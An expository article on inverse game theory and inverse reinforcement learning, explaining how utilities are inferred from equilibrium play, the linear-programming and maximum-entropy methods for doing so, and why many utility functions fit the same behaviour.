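# Inverse game theory and inverse reinforcement learning across levels of abstraction

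## What is being inferred, and at which levels?

Inverse game theory starts from players' behaviour and looks for preferences that would produce it, whereas ordinary game theory takes the preferences as given and predicts the behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is the same inverse problem for a single agent that acts over time.

Suppose a firm cuts its prices. An observer who sees the cut but not the firm's books or meetings can ask what the firm wants, such as profit this quarter or the ruin of a rival. She can also ask what its managers want, since a manager whose bonus depends on units sold may favour a cut that loses the owners money. If the cut was one of a series, she can ask what each step was for. She has to answer all these questions from the same evidence, and the answers may differ without contradicting one another.

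### Games and equilibria

A game consists of players, a list of actions for each player, and a utility function for each. The utility function (also called a payoff function) assigns a number to every outcome, higher for outcomes the player prefers. Let the firm and one rival each set a high or a low price, and let each one's utility be its weekly profit in thousands of dollars, with these invented figures (the firm's profit comes first in each cell):

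| | Rival: high | Rival: low |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm: high** | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| **Firm: low** | 14, 2 | 5, 5 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Here the only Nash equilibrium is for both firms to charge the low price, because each firm earns more at the low price whatever the other does (14 instead of 10 if the other charges the high price, and 5 instead of 2 if it charges the low price). A strategy can also be random, like that of a penalty taker who shoots left half the time.

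A correlated equilibrium drops the independence. It is a distribution over joint actions such that no player gains by departing from the action drawn for them. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, compare the draw to a traffic light. One driver gets green and the other red, and each does best to obey, because each knows how the light will have instructed the other. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, write the condition as an inequality. Let $p$ be the distribution over joint actions, $u_i$ the utility function of player $i$, and $a_{-i}$ the actions of everybody else. Then for every player, every action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$,

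$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i,a_{-i})\,u_i(a_i,a_{-i}) \;\ge\; \sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i,a_{-i})\,u_i(a_i',a_{-i}).$$

The left side is what the player gets by following the draw $a_i$, and the right side is what the player would get by switching to $a_i'$ each time $a_i$ came up. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' draws are independent.

A quantal response equilibrium allows for players' mistakes. Players choose better actions more often, but not always, and each player's expectations account for the others' errors. In the most common version, the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(\lambda \times \text{expected utility})$, where $\lambda$ measures how closely players follow their interest. In the price game, each firm charges the low price half the time at $\lambda = 0$, about 83 per cent of the time at $\lambda = 0.5$, and more than 99 per cent of the time at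 $\lambda = 2$.

The observer's inference depends on which equilibrium she assumes. Suppose the firm charges the high price one week in six. If she assumes a Nash equilibrium, she must conclude that the firm finds the two prices equally good, since otherwise it would always charge the better one. If she assumes a quantal response equilibrium, the same record fits a firm that clearly prefers the low price but sometimes charges the high one by mistake.

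### One agent over time

For a single agent the standard model is the Markov decision process. It has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward function, which gives a number for each state and action. A shopkeeper clearing winter coats is an example: the state is the number of coats left, the action is this week's price, the transition probabilities describe how many coats are likely to sell at that price, and the reward is the week's takings. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, such as "halve the price whenever more than fifty coats remain". Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, state the usual objective, which the agent's policy is assumed to maximise:

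$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$ per week, ten dollars next week count as nine today.

In a Markov game, several agents share an environment, and their joint action changes its state and therefore their later payoffs. For example, two coat shops on the same street play a Markov game, because each price cut draws customers from the other shop and changes how much stock both have the following week.

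### The two inverse problems

In the inverse problem for games, the observer knows the players, their actions and the equilibrium $p$, but not the utilities. Kuleshov and Schrijvers define the task as finding utilities under which the inequality above holds for every player and every pair of actions, or reporting that none exist. Finding such utilities is called *rationalising* the behaviour. They also let the observer see several games at once. In their example, a group of drivers commutes every day over the same network, with some roads closed on some days, and the drivers' utilities have to account for the traffic on all of the days together. With $p$ fixed, the inequality is linear in the utilities, so a linear programme can solve the problem.

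If both firms charge the low price every week, the observer learns only that the firm's utility for (low, low) is at least its utility for (high, low). She learns nothing about how the firm would value a week in which the rival kept its price high, because no such week occurred. Because observations like this reveal so little, some recent work estimates all the payoffs that fit them. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026), for example, estimates the whole *feasible set*, meaning every pair of payoff matrices for which the observed strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and adds no principle for choosing among them.

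Russell posed the problem for a single agent in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and Ruiz-Serra and Harré reproduce his statement of it in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* (2023). An observer has to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising. She has measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, its sensory inputs if she needs them, and a model of the environment if there is one.

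Formally, the problem starts with a Markov decision process without its reward function and the policy of an agent presumed to act optimally. Çelikok and colleagues define the feasible set of reward functions using two quantities. $V(s)$ is the agent's expected discounted reward from state $s$ if it follows its policy. $Q(s,a)$ is its expected discounted reward if it takes action $a$ once in state $s$ and follows the policy afterwards. A reward function is feasible when $Q(s,a) - V(s) \le 0$ for every state and action, so that no single departure from the policy increases the agent's expected reward. This is the one-agent counterpart of the equilibrium condition.

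Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had characterised this set for a finite number of states. Write $T_1$ for the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy, $T_a$ for the table under some other action $a$, and $R$ for the list of rewards, one per state. The condition is

$$(T_1 - T_a)(I - \gamma T_1)^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every alternative } a.$$

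The product $(I - \gamma T_1)^{-1}R$ gives the value of each state under the policy. So the inequality requires the observed action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those the alternative leads to.

If $R = 0$, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any policy. Likewise, if every utility is zero, both sides of the game inequality are zero for any $p$. An all-zero utility is therefore consistent with any behavior, since a firm that cares about no outcome has no reason to prefer one price to another. Ng and Russell treat this degeneracy as a key issue and address it by choosing, among the feasible rewards, one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. Kuleshov and Schrijvers require the utility parameters to sum to one. This excludes the all-zero utility, but in some games it still allows a utility function that gives every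 outcome the same value, which is no more informative.

Excluding trivial answers can also leave no answer at all. Waugh and colleagues point out that agents are imperfect and models of their surroundings are approximate, so there may be no remaining reward function that makes the observed behaviour optimal. The observer of the price cut faces both problems. She learns something about the firm from a utility function that fits the record only to the extent that she had already ruled out, on other grounds, functions that would fit any record.

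### Where the question came from

Economists met the same obstacle in revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938. A shopper who buys a bundle of goods when another was cheaper reveals that she prefers the bundle she bought. Samuelson assumed that the economist could observe the shopper's whole demand function, while Sydney Afriat, in 1967, worked from a finite list of purchases. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, note that a constant utility function rationalises every such list, so the hypothesis that shoppers maximise utility is testable only with a further assumption, usually that they prefer more goods to fewer.

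With that in place some records become impossible. Take a shopper who buys two litres of milk in a week when milk costs 2 and bread 1, and two loaves in a week when bread costs 2 and milk 1. In the first week she could have had the two loaves and change to spend on more, so she must strictly prefer the milk. By the same reasoning about the second week she must strictly prefer the bread. Afriat's theorem establishes that cycles of this sort are the only thing that can go wrong. If a record contains none, then there are numbers $u^t$ and positive numbers $\lambda^t$, one of each per purchase, with

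$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t\cdot(x^s - x^t) \quad \text{for all } s, t,$$

where $x^t$ is the bundle bought at prices $p^t$. One can read $u^t$ as the utility of that bundle and $\lambda^t$ as the worth of an extra dollar at the time. From these numbers Dziewulski and colleagues build a continuous, concave, strictly increasing utility function that explains every purchase. Kuleshov and Schrijvers took over this way of describing utilities, by linear inequalities that leave less room as observations accumulate.

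Ng and Russell's paper brought the problem to machine learning. They had two uses in mind: learning a skill from someone who already has it, and finding out what reward a natural system optimises. Their algorithms covered the case where the observer knows the whole policy and the more realistic case where she has only a finite set of recorded trajectories. Engineers later used methods of this kind to build helicopter autopilots.

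Waugh and colleagues extended the problem to games in 2011, calling it the inverse equilibrium problem. They argued that a player in a game cannot simply maximise, because the result depends on what the others do. They therefore replaced optimality with regret, the amount a player would gain by systematically replacing one action with another. They also observed that econometricians had long worked on a closely related problem, estimating firms' production costs and markups from product features and sales. This is nearly the same as the price-cut example, except that the econometricians assumed that each firm's pricing policy was fixed and that the observed behaviour was accurate. "Inverse game theory" is the title of a paper by Kuleshov and Schrijvers, which later authors usually date to 2015. Çelikok and colleagues list older names for much the same inquiry, including model estimation and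 inverse optimisation.

Inverse reinforcement learning and inverse game theory are less distinct than their names suggest. Çelikok and colleagues study agents whose objective is a concave function of how often they visit each state and take each action there, instead of a plain sum of rewards. One example is an agent who weighs reward against the mental effort of departing from habit. They prove that recovering such an agent's reward is equivalent to an inverse game problem in a large population of identical players.

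### What "level" means

The observer of the price cut had several questions because she could describe the firm at several levels, and the word covers different things.

One is the distance between an action and its purpose. Suppose the price cut costs the firm 5 this week and brings in 10 the next, once the rival has closed. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cut is worth $-5 + 9 = 4$, so the firm should make it. With a discount factor of 0.4, it is worth $-5 + 4 = -1$, so the firm should not. An observer who looks only at the week of the cut might infer that the firm likes losing money. Agents can also choose a practised sequence of actions as a unit, such as "undercut the rival until it leaves the street". Reinforcement learning researchers call such a sequence, together with its stopping rule, an *option*. The observer can then try to explain either each weekly price or the decision to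 start the campaign.

Descriptions of the state can also be fine or coarse. A fine description of the market records every price in every shop, and a coarse one records whether trade is brisk or slack. Most methods need some coarseness to work. Ruiz-Serra and Harré describe the standard practice of writing the reward as a weighted sum of chosen features, so that two situations with the same features must have the same reward. Kuleshov and Schrijvers do something similar for games. In a congestion game, a driver's cost depends on how many cars share each road and not on whose cars they are. In a graphical game, a player's utility depends only on the player's own action and those of a few neighbours. With ten players and two actions each, an unrestricted utility function has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ entries, while one in a graphical game where each player has two neighbours has $2^3 = 8$.

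The saving is large, but a description can be too coarse to capture the behaviour. A firm that cuts its prices whenever its warehouse is full will look erratic to an observer who records only the season, and the observer may mistake the firm's strict rule for error.

A company can look like an agent with goals, and so can each of its employees. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* separates "horizontal" relations, between agents at the same level, from "vertical" ones, between a composite agent and its parts. Nearly all of game theory concerns horizontal relations. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit says that, as far as he knows, nobody has good mathematics for vertical ones. He wants a theory in which the objects at each level are of the same type, so that a company is an agent in the same sense as its employees. His claim about the lack of mathematics is probably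 a little too sweeping. Dziewulski and colleagues cite economists' work on the collective household, a model that treats a family's purchases as the joint result of members with different preferences. This is a modest example of a vertical relation with testable consequences. Whether it helps to call a given company an agent is a separate question that needs a test.

Game theorists also use "levels" to rank players by how deeply they reason about one another. At a low level, a firm planning a price cut expects its rival to hold its price. One level up, it expects the rival to foresee the cut and respond. Ruiz-Serra and Harré describe a model by Yoshida and colleagues in which each agent reasons recursively about the others' choices, up to some "level of sophistication". The agents in that model all have the same rewards and know them, so the observer infers only how deeply they reason. In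 inverse game theory, the observer usually assumes an equilibrium, which fixes how well the players anticipate one another, and infers what they want. In an actual market, both may be unknown. A firm that cut its prices may want to drive its rival out, or it may only have expected the rival to cut first.

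## How are utilities computed from an equilibrium?

An observer who knows how often the players choose each joint action can write down linear inequalities whose solutions are the utilities that rationalise the play.

### A driver and a parking inspector

A driver parks at the same meter every day. The driver is the row player and either pays (Up) or does not (Down). An inspector is the column player and either patrols the street (Left) or stays away (Right). Over many days, the inspector patrols a quarter of the time, the driver sometimes pays, and neither can predict the other's choice.

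Let $u$ be the driver's utility. If the play is an equilibrium, then on a day when the driver pays, paying must be at least as good on average as not paying:

$$\tfrac14 u(\text{Up},\text{Left})+\tfrac34 u(\text{Up},\text{Right}) \;\ge\; \tfrac14 u(\text{Down},\text{Left})+\tfrac34 u(\text{Down},\text{Right}).$$

On a day when the driver does not pay, the same inequality holds with its sides exchanged. Both can be true only if the two sides are equal, and rearranging gives

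$$u(\text{Up},\text{Left})-u(\text{Down},\text{Left}) = 3\,[\,u(\text{Down},\text{Right})-u(\text{Up},\text{Right})\,].$$

The left side is what the driver saves by paying when the inspector comes, and the bracket on the right is what he saves by not paying when the inspector stays away. If he cares only about the meter fee and the fine, the first saving is the fine minus the fee and the second is the fee, so the fine must be four times as bad for him as the fee.

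The driver's own frequency of paying does not appear in this equation. The observer needs to know from his record only that he sometimes pays and sometimes doesn't. How often he pays constrains only the inspector's payoffs. If he pays nine days in ten, an inspector who mixes between patrolling and staying away must find the two equally good. Suppose a patrol takes some effort and catching a non-payer is worth something to her. Since a patrol catches him one time in ten, a catch must be worth ten times the effort of a patrol.

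When the players' choices are correlated, the equilibrium gives a range instead of an equation. Suppose both players read the same weather forecast, and the inspector patrols on half of the days when the driver pays and on a tenth of the days when he does not. Let $a$ be what the driver saves by paying on a day with a patrol, and $b$ what he saves by not paying on a day without one. For his choices to be optimal, we need $\tfrac12 a \ge \tfrac12 b$ on the days when he pays and $\tfrac{9}{10} b \ge \tfrac{1}{10} a$ on the days when he does not. So $a$ lies between $b$ and $9b$, and the fine may be anything from twice to ten times as bad as the fee.

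The same steps work for any number of players and actions. For each player, the correlated equilibrium condition gives one linear inequality for each action and each alternative to it, so a player with $m$ actions has $m(m-1)$ inequalities. These involve only that player's utilities, so the observer can solve for one player at a time.

### The linear programme

If thirty drivers each choose between a bridge and a tunnel, there are $2^{30}$ joint actions, more than a billion, and an unrestricted utility function has an unknown value for each. Kuleshov and Schrijvers therefore work with *succinct games*, in which a small number of parameters determines every utility.

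They describe such a game with an *outcome matrix* $O_i$ for each player, which has a row for every joint action and a column for every outcome that matters to the player. An entry is 1 if the joint action brings about the outcome and 0 otherwise. If $v_i$ lists the values of the outcomes, then $u_i = O_i v_i$, so the utility of a joint action is the sum of the values of the outcomes it brings about. For one of the thirty drivers, an outcome might be "I am on the bridge and there are twelve cars on it". There are 60 such outcomes, 30 for each road, so the observer has 60 unknowns instead of a billion.

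The matrix still has a billion rows, but nobody has to write it out. Suppose first that the players choose independently. Substituting $O_i v_i$ for $u_i$ in the equilibrium condition and collecting the terms that belong to each outcome $o$ gives

$$\sum_{o} v_i(o)\,\big[\Pr(o \mid i \text{ plays } a_i)-\Pr(o \mid i \text{ plays } a_i')\big]\;\ge\;0.$$

Each coefficient is the amount by which the chosen action makes the outcome more likely than the alternative would. Take three drivers, two of whom choose the bridge with probability 0.8 each. If the third takes the bridge as well, he shares it with both of them with probability 0.64, with one of them with probability 0.32 and with neither with probability 0.04. In the tunnel the same probabilities apply in reverse. Writing $B_k$ and $T_k$ for the value of being one of $k$ cars on the bridge or in the tunnel, his choice of the bridge implies

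$$0.04B_1+0.32B_2+0.64B_3 \;\ge\; 0.64T_1+0.32T_2+0.04T_3.$$

He would rather have a bridge that is probably full than a tunnel that is probably empty.

With thirty drivers, the other twenty-nine can arrange themselves in about 537 million ways. The observer can avoid listing them by using dynamic programming. She computes the distribution of the number of cars on the bridge for one driver, then updates it for each additional driver, which takes a few hundred steps in total. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that similar shortcuts exist for most of the succinct games in the literature. Besides congestion and graphical games, these include scheduling games, in which jobs compete for machines, and polymatrix games, in which each player plays a separate two-player game against each other player and adds up the payoffs.

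The equilibrium also needs a short description, because a distribution over a billion joint actions would take too long to read. Kuleshov and Schrijvers require it to be a mixture of a modest number of distributions in each of which the players choose independently. A traffic light is a mixture of two: one driver goes and the other stops, or the reverse. A Nash equilibrium needs only one. The observer computes the coefficients for each part of the mixture and adds them with the appropriate weights. She then solves

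$$\text{minimise } \sum_i f(v_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_{ijk}\cdot v_i\ge 0 \ \text{ for all } i,j,k,\qquad \sum_o v_i(o)=1 \ \text{ for all } i,$$

where $c_{ijk}$ holds the coefficients for player $i$'s comparison of action $j$ with action $k$. To find any one solution she can set $f$ to zero, which leaves a linear programme. A different $f$ can favour, say, utilities with few non-zero entries. If she sees the players in several games, she adds the inequalities from each game and keeps the same unknowns. Both the number of unknowns and the number of inequalities grow polynomially with the number of players, and the ellipsoid method, a standard algorithm for linear programmes, solves the result in polynomial time.

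Positive rescaling alone cannot always meet the requirement that the values sum to one. With a fee of 1 and a fine of 4, the parking driver's utilities are $-1$ if he pays, whether or not the inspector checks, $-4$ if he parks without paying and is caught, and $0$ if he parks without paying and is not caught. These four values sum to $-6$, so no positive rescaling can make them sum to 1. Adding 2 to each and halving the results gives $0.5$, $0.5$, $-1$ and $1$, which sum to 1 and imply the same choices.

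A utility function that gives every outcome the same value is harder to exclude. Kuleshov and Schrijvers suggest requiring non-negative values and choosing $f$ to maximise their entropy, a measure of how evenly the total is spread. But entropy is highest when all the values are equal, so this would select the uninformative function they want to avoid. It would be safer to require that the player's own choice affects his utility in at least one situation, a condition they impose in their next result.

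### When the structure is also unknown

Kuleshov and Schrijvers also drop the assumption that the observer knows which players affect one another. She sees several graphical games and has a list of candidate graphs for each. She has to choose a graph for each game and find one set of utilities that fits all the games. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that this problem is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve a large family of problems with no known fast algorithm.

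Their proof turns one of those puzzles, 3-SAT, into an inverse game. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true", and the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Each variable becomes a player with the actions True and False, and each clause becomes a game. One extra player, who has only one action, is linked in each game to one of the three players in the clause, and the observer must work out which. In the game for the example clause, the observer sees $x$ and $z$ play True and $y$ play False.

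Kuleshov and Schrijvers arrange the remaining games so that every player is seen playing both True and False while unlinked. An unlinked player must therefore be indifferent between the two. Since each player has to care about something, a linked player must strictly prefer one action. If the observer links $x$ in one game where $x$ plays True and in another where $x$ plays False, no utility function fits. So a consistent choice of links picks out one true statement in each clause, which solves the puzzle.

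The result concerns the worst case. With three candidate graphs for each of ten games, the observer can try all 59,049 combinations and solve a small linear programme for each, but with fifty games there are about $7\times10^{23}$, too many to try. If she knows the graphs, the problem is easy even for the games built for the proof.

### Why a Nash equilibrium is easier to explain than to find

Utilities that rationalise a given Nash equilibrium can be found with a linear programme. Computing a Nash equilibrium from known utilities is thought to be intractable in general, even with two players, although both tasks use the same inequalities.

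Computing an equilibrium means finding both players' probabilities from known utilities. Whether the driver's probabilities are optimal depends on the inspector's, and vice versa, so the conditions contain products of unknowns. The solver must also work out which actions the players use, and the number of possible sets of actions doubles with each action added. In the inverse problem, the observer already knows the probabilities, so each product of unknowns becomes a known number times an unknown utility.

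Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, describe the same contrast in terms of convexity. The set of equilibria of a game need not be convex, meaning that a blend of two equilibria may not be an equilibrium. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or if both keep right, but not if each independently keeps left three-quarters of the time. The set of utilities that rationalise given play is convex, because it is defined by linear inequalities, and if two utility functions satisfy these, so does their average. An algorithm that improves its answer step by step can therefore find such utilities without getting stuck at a poor answer.

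### Predicting play from a short record

Kuleshov and Schrijvers assume the observer knows the equilibrium exactly. Waugh and colleagues start from a limited record of the players' actions and want to predict the players' behaviour as well as explain it.

The observer describes each outcome by features, such as minutes travelled and litres of fuel burned, and assumes that utility is a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights $w$. Regret, the average gain in utility from a systematic switch, is then a sum of the average changes in the features, weighted by the same $w$. Suppose that a driver who took the highway whenever she was due to take the back road would on average save three minutes and burn an extra 0.2 litres. These two changes form the *regret vector* for that switch. Whether she regrets not switching depends on $w$, but the observer can compute the regret vector for every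 switch without knowing her preferences.

Let $\tilde\sigma$ be the recorded play, $\hat\sigma$ the observer's prediction, and $R(\sigma,w)$ the largest regret that any switch produces under $\sigma$. Waugh and colleagues require

$$R(\hat\sigma,w)\;\le\;R(\tilde\sigma,w)\quad\text{for every } w.$$

The inequality must hold for every $w$ because the observer does not know the true weights. If it failed for some weights, players with those weights would have more reason to depart from the predicted play than from the play they actually chose.

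A computer cannot check an infinite list of conditions, but Waugh and colleagues prove that the list reduces to a finite one: every regret vector of the prediction must be a weighted average of regret vectors of the record. Each regret vector can be treated as a point, and the points from the record enclose a region. Some choice of $w$ can make a point from the prediction larger than every point from the record exactly when that point lies outside the region. The predictions whose points all lie inside the region form the *inverse correlated equilibrium polytope*, a flat-sided set whose definition does not involve $w$.

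The polytope usually contains infinitely many predictions. From these, Waugh and colleagues select the one with maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the constraints allow. It has the smallest worst-case log-loss, where log-loss is a penalty that grows as the forecast gives less probability to what then happens. The solution has the form

$$\hat\sigma(a)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\sum_{f} \lambda_f\cdot r_f(a)\Big),$$

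where $f$ runs over the possible switches, $r_f(a)$ is the regret vector for switch $f$ at outcome $a$, and $\lambda_f$ is a list of weights that the optimisation produces. The prediction thus gives little probability to outcomes with high regret. Each $\lambda_f$ has one entry per feature and can be read as a set of utility weights, and averaging them gives an estimate of $w$. Utilities are something of a by-product here, whereas for Kuleshov and Schrijvers they are the whole answer.

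An observer who has learned only how often drivers use four routes cannot predict how often they will use a fifth. Describing routes by features such as travel time and fuel cost makes this possible, because a new route has those features too. To predict play in a new game, Waugh and colleagues require regret to be no higher than in the recorded game. They add a penalty for violations in case no prediction can meet this requirement exactly. Their method assumes that players who did well in the old game will also do well in the new one. That seems reasonable for commuters a month after a road opens, but less reasonable on the first morning, when they haven't yet tried it.

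Waugh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rush hour. Seven drivers each chose among four routes, which gives 16,384 possible outcomes. The features were time, distance, fuel and time spent standing still, and the drivers cared mainly about time and slightly about fuel. They computed an approximate correlated equilibrium for these preferences and drew observations from it. With few observations, their method predicted better than counting outcomes, a logistic model, or a single-agent method fitted to each driver separately. It came close to its best performance after 16 observations, about a thousandth of the number of possible outcomes. Counting outcomes overtook it only after 10,000 observations.

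In the transfer test they changed the game and compared the log-loss of their method with that of the logistic model, the only rival that could make predictions for a game it had not seen (lower is better):

| Change to the game | Logistic model | Maximum-entropy method |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| An eighth driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| A fuel shortage | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Construction on the main road | 3.345 | 2.965 |

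For comparison, the true behaviour scored about 2.7 and a uniform guess about 6.8. The second figure seems too low, because a uniform guess over 16,384 outcomes should score 9.7 with natural logarithms or 14 with logarithms to base 2, and more with an eighth driver. The ranking of the methods is therefore easier to trust than the size of the gaps between them. The simulation also favoured the method, because the drivers' behaviour had the low regret it relies on.

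### Choosing the most central utilities

Firms that set prices can choose any number in a range, so the observer cannot list every alternative. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach*, replace the list with a condition on slopes. Let $x_i^*$ be player $i$'s observed action. If each player's utility $U_i$ has a single peak in that player's own action, and some further standard assumptions hold, then $x^*$ is a Nash equilibrium exactly when

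$$\sum_i \frac{\partial U_i}{\partial x_i}(x^*)\,(x_i-x_i^*)\;\le\;0\quad\text{for every possible } x.$$

If a firm could increase its profit by raising its price slightly, the slope would be positive, and a slightly higher price would violate the condition. Cui and colleagues assume that utility is linear in its unknown parameters, so each observed equilibrium again gives linear inequalities. The parameters that satisfy all of these inequalities form a cone, a wedge with its tip at zero.

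They pick the *incenter* of the cone, the direction that makes the largest angle with the nearest part of its boundary. Suppose there are two parameters and the data allow any direction between 10 and 70 degrees. The incenter points at 40 degrees and can be wrong by at most 30, while an estimate at the edge could be wrong by 60. With more parameters, the incenter may not have the smallest worst-case error. The stronger argument for it is that small errors in the data, which shift the boundary slightly, are least likely to exclude it.

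When a firm's best price lies strictly inside the permitted range, the slope there must be exactly zero, so the inequalities become equations and the cone becomes flat. A flat cone has no interior, so no direction in it is safely away from the boundary, and Cui and colleagues' formula for the exact incenter does not apply. In practice they minimise a loss function that permits violations. For each observed equilibrium, the algorithm finds the deviation that most violates the condition, including a safety margin, under the current parameters, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the violation. This also lets them use data from players who are only close to equilibrium.

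Cui and colleagues tested their two methods on simulated markets with known parameters. For a market in which three firms choose how much to produce, they drew 50 random sets of parameters and computed 500 equilibria from each for estimation and 500 for testing. The better method also uses prior knowledge that the game is monotone (strict monotonicity rules out a second equilibrium). Its average distance from the true parameters was 0.562, compared with 1.089 for the best alternative, and its error in predicting the firms' output was 1.245, compared with 3.203. In a price competition between two firms, the corresponding parameter errors were 0.663 and 0.979. All the parameter vectors were normalised first. If that means scaling them to length one, an error of 0.562 is an angle of about 33 degrees, which is clearly better than the alternatives but still far from the true parameters.

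The method's main practical advantage is that it scales to larger problems. Cui and colleagues calculate that an earlier approach by Bertsimas and colleagues needs more than 120,000 constraints for four players and 500 observations. They could not run the earlier approach on a 76-link model of the Sioux Falls road network, so they could compare the method only with random guessing, and beating random guessing is weak evidence of accuracy.

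### Utilities against deviations

Goktas and colleagues turn the search into a contest between two imaginary players. One, the *stabiliser*, chooses the utility parameters $\theta$. The other, the *destabiliser*, chooses a deviation $y_i$ for each of the real players, trying to show that the observed play $x^\dagger$ was a mistake. They solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{y}\ \sum_i \big[\,u_i(y_i,x^\dagger_{-i};\theta)-u_i(x^\dagger;\theta)\,\big].$$

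The sum is the players' total gain from deviating. It reaches zero when no deviation helps anyone, and the parameters then rationalise the play.

In the parking meter example, suppose the stabiliser begins with a fine three times as bad as the fee. Not paying is then, on average, three-quarters as bad as paying, so the destabiliser proposes never paying, and the stabiliser responds by making the fine worse. If it makes the fine six times as bad as the fee, not paying becomes one and a half times as bad as paying, so the destabiliser proposes always paying, and the stabiliser makes the fine less severe. With small enough steps, they settle on a fine four times as bad as the fee. Goktas and colleagues prove that such a procedure reaches any required precision in polynomial time, provided that each player's payoff is concave in that player's own action and each player's regret is convex in the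 parameters. For games played over many steps, their bound on the procedure's running time is still polynomial, but halving the permitted error multiplies it by about a thousand.

The method was tested on 500 simulated games of each of several kinds to see whether it recovers the true parameters. In two-firm markets, it recovered the firms' costs in 95.2 per cent of cases when firms chose quantities and 78 per cent when they chose prices. Other simulated markets had buyers with fixed budgets dividing up a limited supply of goods. When each buyer's utility was a weighted sum of the goods, the method recovered the budgets every time if it knew the weights. When it had to infer both the budgets and the weights, it recovered them in 12 per cent of cases. Players could still gain an average of only 0.0119 by deviating, so in most of these markets the method had found wrong parameters that nearly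 rationalised the play.

Even these rates probably overstate how well the algorithm would work in practice. In the appendix to a later version, Goktas and colleagues explain that they stopped the algorithm once its estimate came close to the true parameters. An observer of a real market could not do that because she would not know the true parameters.

### Spanish electricity prices

Real data usually contain prices and quantities that some equilibrium may have produced, but not the equilibrium itself. Goktas and colleagues therefore look for a *simulacrum*, which consists of parameters together with an equilibrium that reproduces the observations on average. They add a second term to the objective, the squared difference between simulated and actual observations. Because the equilibrium is unknown, they again face the difficulty of computing one, and they can guarantee only that they find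 a point where small changes bring no further improvement.

Goktas and colleagues applied this to the Spanish electricity market, which they modelled as a game between resellers and consumers. Resellers set prices for today and tomorrow, and consumers decide how much to buy at each price. Consumers' utilities are linear, so electricity today can substitute for electricity tomorrow. They fitted the model to hourly prices and total demand, then compared its price forecasts with those of ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts a series from its own past values and errors. They report a mean squared error "twice as low" as ARIMA's, which means the typical error was about 30 per cent lower.

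The result is encouraging for a model built from preferences, but there are reasons to discount it. Goktas and colleagues do not give the two error figures, and they report the best results from five random seeds. They say they retrained both models on data up to December 2018 and tested them on data from January 2018 onwards, so the training data may have included a year of the test data. That overlap would have helped both models, though not necessarily by the same amount. The test also measures only how well the model forecasts prices, not whether it recovers the true utilities of Spanish electricity consumers, which nobody knows. In the simulated markets, parameters that fitted the observed play well were often wrong.

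## Why do many utilities fit the same play?

Whether play is an equilibrium depends only on how much each player would gain or lose by switching actions. Two utility functions that agree on these gains and losses predict the same behaviour, so no amount of data from a one-shot game can distinguish them.

### What equilibrium play leaves out

Two changes to a player's utilities never disturb an equilibrium: multiplying them all by a positive number, and adding an amount that depends only on what the others do. For a two-player game, *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (2019) gives both changes in one formula. If $A$ is the table of the row player's utilities, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the altered table is

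$$\tilde A = \alpha A + \mathbf{1}_m u^{\mathsf T},\qquad \alpha>0,$$

where $u$ lists one amount for each of the opponent's actions and the column of ones, $\mathbf{1}_m$, adds that amount to every entry in the matching column. Adding the same constant everywhere is a special case. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proves that among transformations that act on each player and each strategy separately, only these preserve the Nash equilibria of every game. Squaring a player's utilities, if they are all positive, keeps the ranking of outcomes and therefore any equilibrium in which nobody randomises. But it generally changes the probabilities in an equilibrium where players do randomise.

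The lost information can matter a great deal. Take the price game between the firm and its rival, and subtract 8 from each firm's utility whenever the *other* firm charges the high price:

| | Rival: high | Rival: low |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm: high** | 2, 2 | 2, 6 |
| **Firm: low** | 6, 2 | 5, 5 |

The low price is still better by 4 against a high price and by 3 against a low one, so the firms behave identically in the two games. If they could agree on high prices, each firm would get 10 instead of 5 in the original game, but 2 instead of 5 in the altered game. A regulator who has only the record of prices therefore cannot tell whether the price war hurts the firms.

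Game theorists call the part of a player's utility that depends only on the other players' strategies the *nonstrategic component* (*Decomposition of games*, 2019). *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) proves that this component does not affect the equilibria but fundamentally affects their efficiency. To learn about this component, the regulator would need to see a different kind of choice, such as whether the firm would pay to have its rival's price raised.

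Each player's utility has its own unknown multiplier $\alpha$, so the observer also cannot tell which of two players cares more about the result, or add their utilities together.

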